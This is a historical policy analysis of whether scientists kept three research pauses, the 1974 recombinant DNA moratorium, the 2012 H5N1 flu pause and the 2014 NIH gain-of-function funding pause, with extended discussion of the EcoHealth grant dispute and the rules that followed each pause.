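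Fredrickson's day-by-day account of the Asilomar conference includes no accusation that a colleague had broken the pause, although the meeting was a good opportunity to make one. Molecular biologists from 13 countries attended, along with 16 journalists, and several of the scientists attacked one another's expertise, grammar and draft rules. An activist group, Science for the People, circulated an open letter there saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Beckwith and other working biologists helped write the letter, and they would have had both the contacts to hear of a breach and a motive to publicise it. Fredrickson mentions no breach in his summary of their demands.

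Fredrickson also argues that secrecy makes little sense in experimental science, because researchers get credit for a discovery only by publishing it first. The need to publish would have discouraged cheating in 1974, since nobody could publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it. But a laboratory could have done the work in the autumn, waited for the pause to end in February and then published as if it had started in March. Colleagues might have suspected something only if the results came too quickly.

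### How a later breach came out

Colleagues did become suspicious in this way in 1977, over research at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). By then the pause was over and NIH had rules for recombinant DNA work. One rule required researchers to use NIH-certified vectors, which are pieces of DNA that carry genes into cells. Cook-Deegan gives the dates in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission.

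An NIH committee provisionally approved a new vector in mid-January 1977, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, used it to clone the rat gene for insulin, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it for the rat growth hormone gene. On 1 March, Ullrich and his colleagues learned that they had broken the rules. William Rutter, who headed both the laboratory and the department, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director and recommended destroying the bacteria that carried the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March and cloned the gene again after NIH certified a different vector in April.

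Rutter and a colleague announced the achievement at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt, which reporters did not know about. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the scientists had admitted the violation and that others in the field were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules.

A university department head and a senior NIH official therefore both knew of a breach for months before the public did. In June 1977, an outsider could honestly have said that they knew of no violation of the NIH rules. In the winter of 1974, when no agency had rules for a researcher to confess to breaking, scientists could likewise have broken the pause without the public knowing.

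The UCSF breach, however, came out within the year, although those involved had good reason to keep it quiet. Historians, journalists and lawyers have since studied the early years of gene cloning in great detail, partly because the patents became so valuable. If a prominent laboratory had broken the 1974 pause, somebody would probably have talked by now. This is better evidence of compliance than the lack of reported violations at the time, but it is weaker for obscure laboratories and for experiments that failed and left nothing to publish.

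Cook-Deegan describes two further disputed cases, one over experiments at Harvard without a required agreement between the university and NIH, and one over the introduction of recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy. These cases don't establish that scientists keep their own promises better than official rules, because the NIH rules were in force for years, while the pause lasted seven months, and many more laboratories were doing the work by 1977. The rules were also intricate enough to break by accident, as Cook-Deegan believes the UCSF group did. Ullrich had to know whether a vector was approved or certified, as well as what DNA he was joining, which was all a researcher had to know in 1974.

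Commercial pressure had also grown since the Berg letter appeared, when hardly anyone was competing for money from cloned genes. Yi describes an intense, commercially driven race to clone genes after Asilomar and treats the UCSF case as part of it.

The UCSF breach also probably did not increase the risk to the public. According to Cook-Deegan, the certified vector that Ullrich used the second time was less safe than the uncertified one, and technically inferior.

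### The Soviet weapons programme

Governments can keep secrets for much longer than universities. According to a 2014 account by the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Grace, Soviet researchers used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons, and this came to light only after the Soviet Union fell. Their reported aims included making germs more harmful and resistant to existing antibiotics.

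The second of these aims overlaps with what the Berg letter asked scientists to defer. The signers worried that someone would accidentally spread antibiotic resistance to new bacteria, which a weapons laboratory might want to do deliberately. A warning from eleven American scientists that such work could be dangerous would hardly have deterred such a laboratory, and might even have made the work look more promising.

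The organisers of Asilomar knew about this gap. Berg told Grace that people at the time often suspected the Russians of such research and thought the Americans might be doing it too. He and his colleagues felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it, so they kept it off the agenda. One of the conference's working groups still called for a treaty banning genetically altered microbes for military purposes.

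Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. According to Fredrickson, their spokesman said at the end that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He may well have meant it, but he could not have spoken for secret military laboratories and may have known nothing about them.

It is less clear whether the Soviet programme broke the pause. The Berg letter addressed scientists throughout the world, so read literally, it included those who worked on weapons. If any of them did one of the deferred experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, not all scientists kept the pause. But the account Grace quotes does not date any experiment to those seven months. The technique was new and the best materials were in California, so the Soviet work may have come later.

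The programme is stronger evidence about whom the pause covered. If the danger had been real, a voluntary pause would have done nothing about the laboratories most willing to create it. Coverage was probably very high among university researchers who published their work and close to zero among people who made weapons. Nobody in 1974 could have said how many people were making weapons.

### What held researchers to the pause

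It was not obvious beforehand that researchers would listen. According to Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, Baltimore worried that such a small group, however distinguished, might not be able to bring about a moratorium. The closest precedent Time could find dated from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The Berg letter instead asked researchers not to do the experiments at all.

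The signers' standing helped the 1974 pause hold. Krimsky likened their names to a "Who's Who in molecular biology", and a young researcher who defied them could expect to meet them later as reviewers, employers or rivals. They had also put their own work on hold. Cohen and Boyer were the leading experts on the plasmid technique, so nobody could dismiss the signers as outsiders trying to restrain a field they did not understand.

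Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that the field's small size made agreement easier. People who know one another agree more easily and are more likely to hear about a colleague who cheats. In 1974 many of them also still had to ask Cohen, who had helped call for the pause, for his plasmid, so a laboratory that wanted to break the pause might first have had to write to him.

Funders probably mattered too, though less during the pause than afterwards. NIH, which dominated funding in the US, also gave grants to some leading European laboratories, including two at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The National Library of Medicine notes that NIH could withhold support from people who ignored its rules, but those rules came in 1976. In 1974 researchers could only guess how a breach would affect their next grant application, though most would have expected it to count against them because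 the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed the letter.

In Britain, the Medical Research Council provided most of the funding for the half-dozen most productive laboratories in the field. It responded to the letter by setting up the Ashby Working Party to work out how British science should react. This was not an order to stop, but a biologist who depended on the council would have been rash to go ahead while its advisers were deliberating.

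The pause was also easy to keep. Researchers knew that a conference early in 1975 would reconsider it, so they could expect to wait months rather than years. Grace reports that the committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly to make others more likely to accept it. Many laboratories were still learning the technique and could not have done the deferred experiments by February, so they gave up nothing by complying. This makes the "universal" compliance less impressive than it sounds. Curtiss's pledge is more impressive because he had to stop work he had already begun.

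Watson recalled that the restrictions delayed his experiments by a couple of years, mostly after the pause had ended, while he waited for rules and suitable facilities. Nobody knows whether researchers would have kept a purely voluntary pause for that long.

Fear of legislation, a popular explanation, fits the timing of the later rules better than that of the pause. Grace writes that participants and critics often describe a wish to avoid outside regulation as a large motive at Asilomar. The most frightening talk there, in which a law professor explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries, came on the evening before the pause ended. It may have persuaded people to accept strict rules the next morning, but it can't have influenced what they had done since July. Congress became a serious threat even later. Cook-Deegan counts two bills to regulate the research by March 1977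 and fourteen more over the next few years.

However, scientists were already worried about losing the public's confidence in 1974. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that by 1973 researchers broadly agreed they would keep that confidence only by accepting some explicit government regulation of laboratory design and routines. If this is right, many of them expected rules and wanted a say in writing them. A scandal during the pause would have weakened their case for being trusted with that role.

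Peterson also observes that in most fields such worries would have led to pressure to be careful, without anyone suggesting a halt. Biologists in 1974 had an unusual combination of respected leaders, a small field and a short wait. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because all three were present in a single case.

### Stanford's patent application

In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique for cloning genes. It named two signers of the Berg letter, Cohen and Boyer, as the inventors.

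The idea of a patent came from Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's technology licensing. He approached Cohen and Berg after reading a *New York Times* article about the experiment that put toad DNA into bacteria. According to Yi, Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profits from their research to private companies. Cohen filed a formal description of the invention with Stanford on 24 June 1974, about a month before the letter appeared in print.

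That description relied on work he and Boyer had done with colleagues since the winter of 1972, and on three papers published between November 1973 and May 1974. The date of the application had more to do with patent law than with the pause, because US law gave inventors a year from publication to apply and that year was running out.

The application did not break the pause. The Berg letter asked scientists to put off certain experiments, and the application described experiments that the inventors had finished and published before the letter appeared.

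People at Stanford knew it looked bad for the university to seek a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". In a memo of 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers described a discussion with Stanford biochemists about how other scientists would see the university's motives. The group considered dropping the application, giving the invention to an outside body or carrying on as planned. Stanford's lawyer assured them that neither Cohen nor Boyer would benefit personally. Yi cites Cobb's finding that Berg feared publicity about the patent could derail the discussion of safety.

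Some of the inventors' collaborators objected. John Morrow, first author on the toad paper, and Robert Helling, who had worked on an earlier one, refused to sign statements giving up any claim to be co-inventors. Morrow also asked how Stanford could patent methods that NIH had mainly paid for.

The details of the pause do not fit well with the suspicion that the signers wanted to hold back their rivals while they secured the rights. The pause did not rule out the most obviously profitable work, such as putting animal genes into bacteria to make hormones. A patent on a technique also earns more when more people use it, so discouraging its use would tend to reduce that income. Still, two of the signers had a financial connection to the technique, at least through their universities, and most of the scientists they asked for restraint did not know it.

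### The flu researchers' year

Fewer people had to keep the 2012 pause, which began with 39 signers. CIDRAP News said the 40 scientists who signed the letter ending it had all signed on in 2012. Either someone joined after the announcement or the description was slightly inaccurate, but neither would affect whether the signers kept their word.

A full list of the laboratories able to do the work would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one. When the pause ended, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Webby named only the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the European Union as ready to resume. Canada had decided to allow the work in laboratories with the highest level of containment, while Japan and the US were still reviewing their policies. The pause's coverage was probably high in January 2012, since Fouchier and Kawaoka had both signed.

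The protection offered by the 2012 pause may have fallen during the year. The two ferret papers came out in May and June, while the pause was in force, and any competent flu laboratory could then read how the two groups had done the work. Osterholm's concern that less careful laboratories would copy it applied to researchers who had not agreed to the pause. No such group is known to have tried during the pause, but a government laboratory or a private company would not have had to announce it.

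Most of the evidence that the signers complied comes from the signers themselves. In January 2013, Fouchier talked about restarting his work and Kawaoka about having to wait longer. Both remarks are consistent with their laboratories having stopped, but neither proves it, and no outsider was responsible for checking.

As in 1975, hostile and well-informed observers were watching. Ebright told CIDRAP News that ending the pause was "premature and irresponsible", and he complained that people with potential conflicts of interest had dominated the official meetings. He had good reason to mention any breach he knew of, but he did not allege one in the remarks CIDRAP News reported.

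The signers of the 2012 pause also had strong reasons to keep it. NIH funded both of the main laboratories and backed the pause, so a researcher who broke it risked losing funding and reputation. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted permission to continue, and a secret experiment would have ruined their case that flu researchers could act responsibly. They had also finished their ferret studies, so they gave up less by pausing, and had less to gain from cheating, than a competitor who had been about to start.

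One later paper looks at first sight like a breach of the 2012 pause. Hualan Chen, a virologist at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, had signed the 2012 statement. In May 2013, just over three months after the pause ended, *Science* published her group's research on hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Some of the hybrids spread through the air between guinea pigs.

Guinea pigs are mammals, so the statement would have covered making these viruses. Three months is very little time to do such a study, write it up and get it through peer review, so Chen's group must have done most of the work before the pause ended. Press reports at the time said that they had finished the experiments before the pause began. If so, Chen kept her promise, because the signers had never agreed to stop analysing or publishing old results.

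Chen's critics were mainly worried about the danger. Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called the research appallingly irresponsible and doubted that such laboratories could contain the viruses. Chen argued that a pandemic would be highly likely if hybrids like hers arose in nature, so the risk was worth knowing about. Neither argument settles whether she kept the pause, which depends on whether she finished the experiments in 2011 or did some of them in 2012.

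The earlier date presumably came from Chen's own group. It is plausible, and no evidence against it seems to have emerged. Dated laboratory records could confirm it, but the 2012 statement did not require signers to share theirs.

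## Whether the 2014 funding pause stopped the work it covered

The third pause is better documented than the first two because NIH officials had to decide grant by grant which experiments to stop. They stopped some of the work, including flu research similar to the work that had caused the alarm, but let some covered projects continue. They also ruled that the pause did not apply to a bat coronavirus research grant that later became notorious.

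### How many projects the pause halted

The figure of 18 projects dates from November 2014 and was provisional, since the U.S. Government said only that these projects "might" include covered experiments. When the pause ended three years later, NIH director Francis Collins said it had effectively halted 21 projects, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (McNeil, 2017) in the *New York Times*. NIH had since funded ten of them as exceptions, five on flu and five on MERS.

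Nobody seems to have published a list that explains how the count went from 18 to 21. NIH most likely found more projects after its first search, and it may have dropped a few as well. Both figures count projects, and one grant can pay for many experiments. A laboratory might have stopped a single experiment and continued the rest, so neither figure measures how much research stopped.

If Collins's figure is right, 11 of the 21 projects never got an exception. The pause covered the ten that did, but NIH chose to fund them anyway. Experiments ruled to be outside the pause, by contrast, needed no exception and are probably not among the 21.

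Researchers seeking an exception for urgent public health or security work first contacted the programme officer who managed their grant. Agency staff decided whether the pause covered the experiments and, if it did, whether they might qualify for an exception. Staff then passed those that might qualify to the head of the agency.

NIH does not seem to have published its reasons for granting the ten exceptions. The MERS exceptions are easier to understand than the flu ones. Doctors had known of the disease only since 2012, and by the end of 2017 it had killed about a third of the roughly 2,100 people known to have caught it. Work like Subbarao's mouse model could reasonably count as urgent. Some of the flu exceptions may have been for vaccine work like Kawaoka's, but this is a guess.

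NIH may have granted exceptions for nearly half the projects because it gave in to its own grantees. It is equally possible that the government had made the pause too broad, as Lipsitch and Inglesby complained at the start, and that officials used exceptions to narrow it. Without the reasons for the exceptions, an outsider can't tell how many of the ten were experiments anyone had wanted to stop.

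### Research that stopped

The best evidence that the pause stopped important work comes from two flu projects. Peer reviewers had approved both in 2013, and NIH was already funding them when the pause began. One was about how bird flu viruses spread between mammals, and the other was about airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu. According to HHS, officials found that the pause covered both, and the money went to other research within the same grants. NIH did not release funds for the original work until 2019, after a new review.

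Kawaoka described a similar change in his own laboratory. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* (2017), he said his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause. During the pause, the team had used a safer method, which was allowed because it did not involve live virus, to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and had put off the work that required live virus.

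Other researchers waited. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent much time justifying it. When the pause ended, Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reported that some flu and MERS studies were still on hold, that researchers would have to resubmit the rest, and that some of the research was probably already out of date.

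Most of this evidence comes from NIH's parent department and from scientists who depended on NIH for money, and neither had much reason to report a breach. But scientists who secretly continue their work rarely complain about losing it, and moving money within a grant leaves records. It seems safe to say that the pause stopped some of the experiments its supporters feared most, in laboratories that used US government money for them.

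### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014, five months before the pause, NIH's infectious disease institute gave it a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would cause a new human epidemic. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, led the project. Part of the laboratory work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and EcoHealth paid the institute out of the grant.

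The grant came to NIH's attention in May 2016, when EcoHealth submitted its second-year report. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* (2025), EcoHealth disclosed that its Wuhan partners had already made two hybrid viruses from bat relatives of SARS. They made them in September 2015, eleven months into the pause, without first telling NIH. EcoHealth now proposed to test whether the hybrids could infect cells and mice, and to make similar hybrids related to MERS. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research, got the emails behind its account through a lawsuit.

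On 28 May, NIH told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the pause and gave it 15 days to explain why or why not. In his reply on 8 June, Daszak argued that the pause did not apply to the SARS-like hybrids, because the bat virus they were based on had never been shown to infect people. An earlier study also suggested that they should be no more harmful to animals. He thought it highly unlikely that the MERS-like hybrids would cause disease. He promised that his team would stop and tell NIH if any hybrid grew much better than expected.

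The programme officer sent this reply to more than a dozen NIH scientists and asked whether they had any concerns. Linda Lambert, who headed the institute's respiratory diseases branch, answered that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS-like work had more potential to be gain-of-function, but was satisfied with Daszak's promise to stop. Several colleagues agreed in a sentence or less. One of them, Irene Glowinski, then asked whether NIH money was going to China, and later whether anyone needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's safety arrangements. Her colleagues concluded that the work needed no further approval.

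NIH told EcoHealth on 7 July 2016 that the pause did not cover the work, because nobody could reasonably expect the hybrids to be more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It set a condition modelled on Daszak's own promise. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it came from, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data. Daszak replied that he was happy "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted", although NIH had ruled that the pause had never applied.

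According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the history of the grant, NIH left the condition out of the May 2017 award notice by mistake. Under a new version in June 2018, EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately of any such growth, and further research might need a review, but EcoHealth no longer had to stop.

### The late report

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due that September, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, and NIH had cancelled, reinstated and then suspended the grant. According to the later audit, NIH did not ask about the missing report until July 2021, although its rules called for a reminder within 30 days of the deadline.

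The report described an experiment on mice altered to carry the human protein that these viruses use to enter cells. Mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus. NIH also concluded that the hybrid had probably exceeded the tenfold limit on growth.

On 20 October 2021, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, described the experiment in a letter to members of Congress. He wrote that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had broken the grant's terms by not reporting it right away (NIH 2021). Tabak did not concede that the work was gain-of-function research, but Richard Ebright, the molecular biologist who had opposed the end of the flu pause, thought the letter amounted to that concession. In a post that the Washington Examiner reproduced, Ebright wrote that NIH had corrected "untruthful assertions" by Collins and Fauci.

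Daszak disputed Tabak's account within a week. He said that EcoHealth had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought they probably described different experiments. NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which could have settled the question. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the request to Wuhan, but got no answer.

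The date of the mouse experiment matters because NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. NIH places the experiment in the grant year that began in June 2018. If that is right, the experiment may have broken a condition of the grant, but it could not have broken the pause, which had already ended. If Daszak was right that it belonged to the previous grant year, which began in June 2017, some or all of it may have taken place during the pause. His defence against the charge of late reporting therefore makes a breach of the pause somewhat more plausible.

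### The audit and the debarment

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) is an audit of three NIH grants to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. The auditors read correspondence and reports, interviewed officials and checked 150 transactions. They found that NIH recognized the potential risks of the research but did not monitor it effectively. NIH allowed the fifth-year report to remain missing for nearly two years, so it could not respond to the mouse result while the work was still recent.

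The auditors agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report does not count as immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had told EcoHealth how or how quickly to notify it. They questioned $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending, a small part of the total.

The audit does not settle whether the pause covered the grant, though people on both sides cite it. The auditors said this was a scientific question beyond their scope and expertise, and they drew no conclusion about NIH's ruling. They advised NIH to check whether its staff were following an instruction to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which research to refer for further review. That instruction was part of the rules that replaced the pause, so it can't show that officials broke the rules in force in 2016.

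HHS later barred both organisations from federal funding, a step known as debarment. It debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023, and EcoHealth and Daszak for five years in January 2025. The House Oversight Committee accused them of facilitating gain-of-function research in its press release *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

HHS gave narrower reasons for debarring EcoHealth. It cited the failure to report the virus's growth, the late annual report and the missing notebooks. It also objected to EcoHealth's claims that the two reports described the same experiment and that a computer lockout had kept EcoHealth from filing on time. NIH's records showed no lockout, and Daszak had written in an email that EcoHealth assumed it no longer had to file once NIH renewed the grant. By January 2025 EcoHealth had dismissed him and offered to give up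 all work on recombinant viruses, but HHS thought the changes had come too late to be believable.

HHS did not include breaking the pause among these reasons, and it recounted NIH's 2016 ruling without challenging it. The debarment is therefore good evidence that EcoHealth was an unreliable grantee, but only indirect evidence about whether NIH was right to let the work go ahead.

Both parties criticized EcoHealth. Democrats on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic had concluded that EcoHealth did not cause it. But HHS notes that they also found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan, and that the results in both the fourth-year and fifth-year reports arguably exceeded the limit.

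### NIH's case that it respected the pause

In NIH's defense, its own staff noticed the problem. They questioned EcoHealth, read its explanation and ruled before issuing that year's award notice. They also set a limit on virus growth in case their prediction was wrong. NIH had the final word on doubtful cases among its own grants, so EcoHealth was entitled to rely on the ruling.

The mouse result does not by itself refute the ruling, which depended on what someone could reasonably expect in 2016, a year or more before the result. The limit on growth doesn't prove that NIH expected trouble either, since people often take precautions against things they think unlikely.

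NIH's public defence was less careful. In a May 2021 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NIH (2021) said it had never approved a grant for research that would have made coronaviruses more transmissible or lethal "for humans". The pause applied more widely, to mammals. In October, Tabak argued in a letter to Congress that the research was exempt from special review because these bat viruses had not been shown to infect people. He was applying the definition from the 2017 rules, which is the right one for an experiment done in 2018 or 2019 but does not explain why the work was outside the pause in 2016.

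### The critics' case that NIH evaded it

The pause named "SARS viruses", which critics read as including close relatives of SARS found in bats, especially when researchers combine them to learn whether they can infect people. Ebright told U.S. Right to Know that NIH had approved the work "in clear violation" of the pause, and called Lambert's statement that it was "technically not covered" a deliberate misrepresentation.

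They also object to the way NIH reached its decision. Its officials relied heavily on Daszak, who wanted the money and chose which studies to cite. According to U.S. Right to Know, he cited a paper published three months earlier but did not tell them it had concluded that bat viruses of this kind could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, thought the officials lacked the background to examine Daszak's claims properly.

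*Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022) raises the more basic problem that EcoHealth's proposal did not specify how it would judge whether a hybrid made the mice sicker, and NIH did not ask. NIH set its limit on the virus's growth, which is related to how sick an animal gets but not the same. A hybrid could in principle have made mice much sicker while staying below the limit, and EcoHealth would not have had to stop.

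### Why the two sides disagree

NIH and its critics agree on most of what happened, but disagree over what the 2014 definition meant and whether NIH should have been the one to apply it.

The government had not said which virus a hybrid should be compared with to decide whether it was "enhanced". A hybrid that harmed mice more than the bat virus it came from, but less than SARS, would count as enhanced only when compared with the bat virus. Daszak's argument drew on evidence about weakened SARS, which made the hybrids look mild by comparison. NIH set its own growth limit relative to the original bat virus, and by that measure the later result was clearly an increase. The government had also not said whether a bat virus related to SARS was a "SARS virus".

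In *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, Kim (2021) asked scientists outside NIH whether the mouse experiment was high-risk gain-of-function research, and they did not agree either.

Ebright's phrase "clear violation" therefore seems too strong. The text was vague enough to allow NIH's ruling, and it gave NIH the authority to make one. But NIH made the ruling badly, because its officials knew the question was close enough to put to a committee and then accepted the applicant's prediction with hardly any recorded argument. If they had looked up the recent paper, or asked someone with no stake in the grant, they might well have decided to wait. The government had no reviewer outside the funding agency to check such rulings, so an agency could reduce the pause's scope by reading the text narrowly.

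By the definition of "kept" that suits the earlier pauses, nobody working under this grant broke the pause if NIH's ruling was right. If the critics are right, the Wuhan laboratory did covered work with US money, starting with the first hybrids in September 2015, and NIH failed to stop it.

Neither answer would establish where COVID-19 came from. Tabak's letter included a genetic comparison showing that the bat viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have become it. *Republicans Spin NIH Letter About Coronavirus Gain-of-Function Research* (2021), a fact-checking article, also concluded that the work could not have led to the pandemic virus, and U.S. Right to Know accepts this. The history of this grant can't show whether the pandemic began with some other virus in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

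### What the funding could not control

NIH had a good opportunity to intervene once a year, when it decided whether to release the next instalment of a grant. Between instalments it depended on researchers to honour its request to pause. For example, it learned of the first two EcoHealth hybrids eight months after the Wuhan team had made them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many grant holders agreed to the voluntary pause, how many refused, or how many decided for themselves that it did not apply to them.

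A laboratory that lost NIH funds for an experiment could look for a private sponsor. No case of this during the pause is well known, but a company or private foundation would not have had to report one. When the pause ended, Ebright told McNeil that the new rules should cover all such research, whoever paid for it.

Foreign laboratories were even harder to control. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to NIH Re. EcoHealth* (2021) reports that EcoHealth paid the Wuhan institute almost $600,000. In the 2016 emails, NIH's programme officer put the figure at about $160,000 for each of the grant's last three years. NIH could have withheld that money if it had ruled the other way. But EcoHealth's application described the institute as China's premier centre for virus research, and such a centre could probably have found $160,000 elsewhere for the experiments.

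Funding did not give NIH much information either. NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute and had to work through EcoHealth. HHS found that EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The auditors report that the institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. By then NIH had told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute, so NIH had little funding left to withhold.

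The two debarments show the same weakness, which is that a funder can punish an organisation that needs its money but has little hold over one that can do without it. EcoHealth depended on federal grants, and to avoid losing them it hired lawyers, dismissed its president and promised reforms. It has since dissolved. The Wuhan institute did not reply to the notice that HHS was about to debar it for ten years.

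The US government tried to extend its reach in 2025, when President Trump ordered a new halt to dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH said it would end support for such work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern", including collaborations it did not fund. The dispute over who applies the definition resumed within weeks. According to an NIH post reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute had removed projects they judged to be outside the definition. NIH's principal deputy director overruled them and ordered a temporary pause for the full list. NIH again relied on researchers to identify any other projects, giving them 13 days to report their own work that met the definition, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

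## How the pauses ended and what rules followed

The 1974 pause ended with a vote at a conference, the 2012 pause with a letter from the researchers who had begun it, and the 2014 pause with a notice from the main funder. In all three cases, American laboratories could resume the work only under new rules.

### The vote at Asilomar

In his 2004 article, Berg says one aim of the conference was to decide whether to lift the pause and, if so, on what conditions. He concedes the participants had little data for a scientifically defensible judgment. Some scientists and officials were certain that lifting the pause was a blunder, while others argued that the new molecules posed no risk.

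The organisers got round this disagreement by concentrating on how to contain the work. On the last night they drafted a statement whose main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. They ranked experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than good habits, such as not eating at the bench, while high-risk work needed a sealed-off laboratory with airlocks.

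They also relied on a newer idea, biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This addressed the core of Pollack's 1971 objection, because a bacterium that dies in the human gut cannot spread cancer there.

The rankings were educated guesses. For example, the organisers ranked DNA from warm-blooded animals as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded ones, largely because a mammal's cells seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, though nobody had measured the difference.

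The pause also ended only in part. The organisers still wanted scientists to put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Tumour virus work, which Berg had put off since 1971, could go ahead in a moderate-risk laboratory, but most of it required weakened bacteria that nobody had made yet.

Some biologists faced tighter limits after the pause than during it. The Berg letter, for example, had only asked a biologist cloning assorted fragments of mouse DNA to weigh the risks. After Asilomar, the same experiment required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria. Curtiss, who had stopped his own plasmid experiments in 1974, set out to make a suitable strain, but NIH did not approve it until late 1976.

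A handful of participants voted against the statement as a whole. Historians usually name Watson and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning bacterial geneticist, among them. Both wanted fewer restrictions, Watson because he thought the dangers too speculative to justify the rules, and Lederberg because he feared that provisional advice would become law. People who wanted a longer pause had little say, since the organisers had chosen participants mainly from within the field, and Science for the People had to make its case in an open letter.

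### From the conference to the NIH guidelines

NIH had already set up the advisory committee that the Berg letter called for, and it first met the day after the conference closed. NIH asked its grantees to follow the Asilomar statement until the committee had written guidelines. Some biologists protested that an early draft, in the summer of 1975, was laxer than what the conference had agreed, and the committee tightened it. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Writing them took more than twice as long as the pause had lasted.

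The guidelines turned the four risk levels into four grades of laboratory, from P1 to P4, and combined them with grades of weakened bacteria. NIH also told its grantees not to begin several types of experiment. These included the ones the Asilomar organisers had wanted to defer, as well as the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them, as it could have ignored the pause. But NIH could also change them without an act of Congress, and it did so repeatedly from 1978 onwards, as no sign of the feared hazards appeared. By the early 1980s most ordinary gene cloning was exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Lederberg's fear of a rigid law had not come true, at least at the national level.

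The guidelines are still in force in a much revised form, and institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding (NIH, 2026, table of proposed changes). In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, which would also cover unmodified germs that cause disease in people. NIH says the new policy would reduce red tape for low-risk research, and it gave the public until 19 October to respond (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

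### The Cambridge review board

The scientists had settled the matter among themselves and with their main funder before people who lived near the laboratories had a say. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. The city council held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared a plague, and prominent scientists spoke on both sides.

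In July the council asked Harvard and MIT to pause for three months any work that required either of the two highest levels of containment, and it later extended the request. This local pause lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the one before Asilomar, but politicians had requested it and most of the scientists affected had not wanted it.

The city appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question. Its members included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, according to a fiftieth-anniversary opinion piece in Observer. After months of hearings, the board recommended in January 1977 that the city allow the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council put this into a city ordinance the following month, which required laboratories in Cambridge to follow the rules whoever funded their work.

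Observer calls the board's safeguards strikingly similar to those the Asilomar scientists had recommended. The board's members had nothing to gain from the experiments and had to live near them, so their agreement is some evidence that the scientists hadn't simply written themselves lenient rules. It is not fully independent evidence, because the board started from the NIH guidelines and learned the science from scientists. But the board could have said no, as several of the scientists who testified had urged.

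According to the same piece, biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge because they knew the ground rules. Clear rules may have helped, but companies looking for molecular biologists already had good reason to be near Harvard and MIT.

### The flu researchers' declaration

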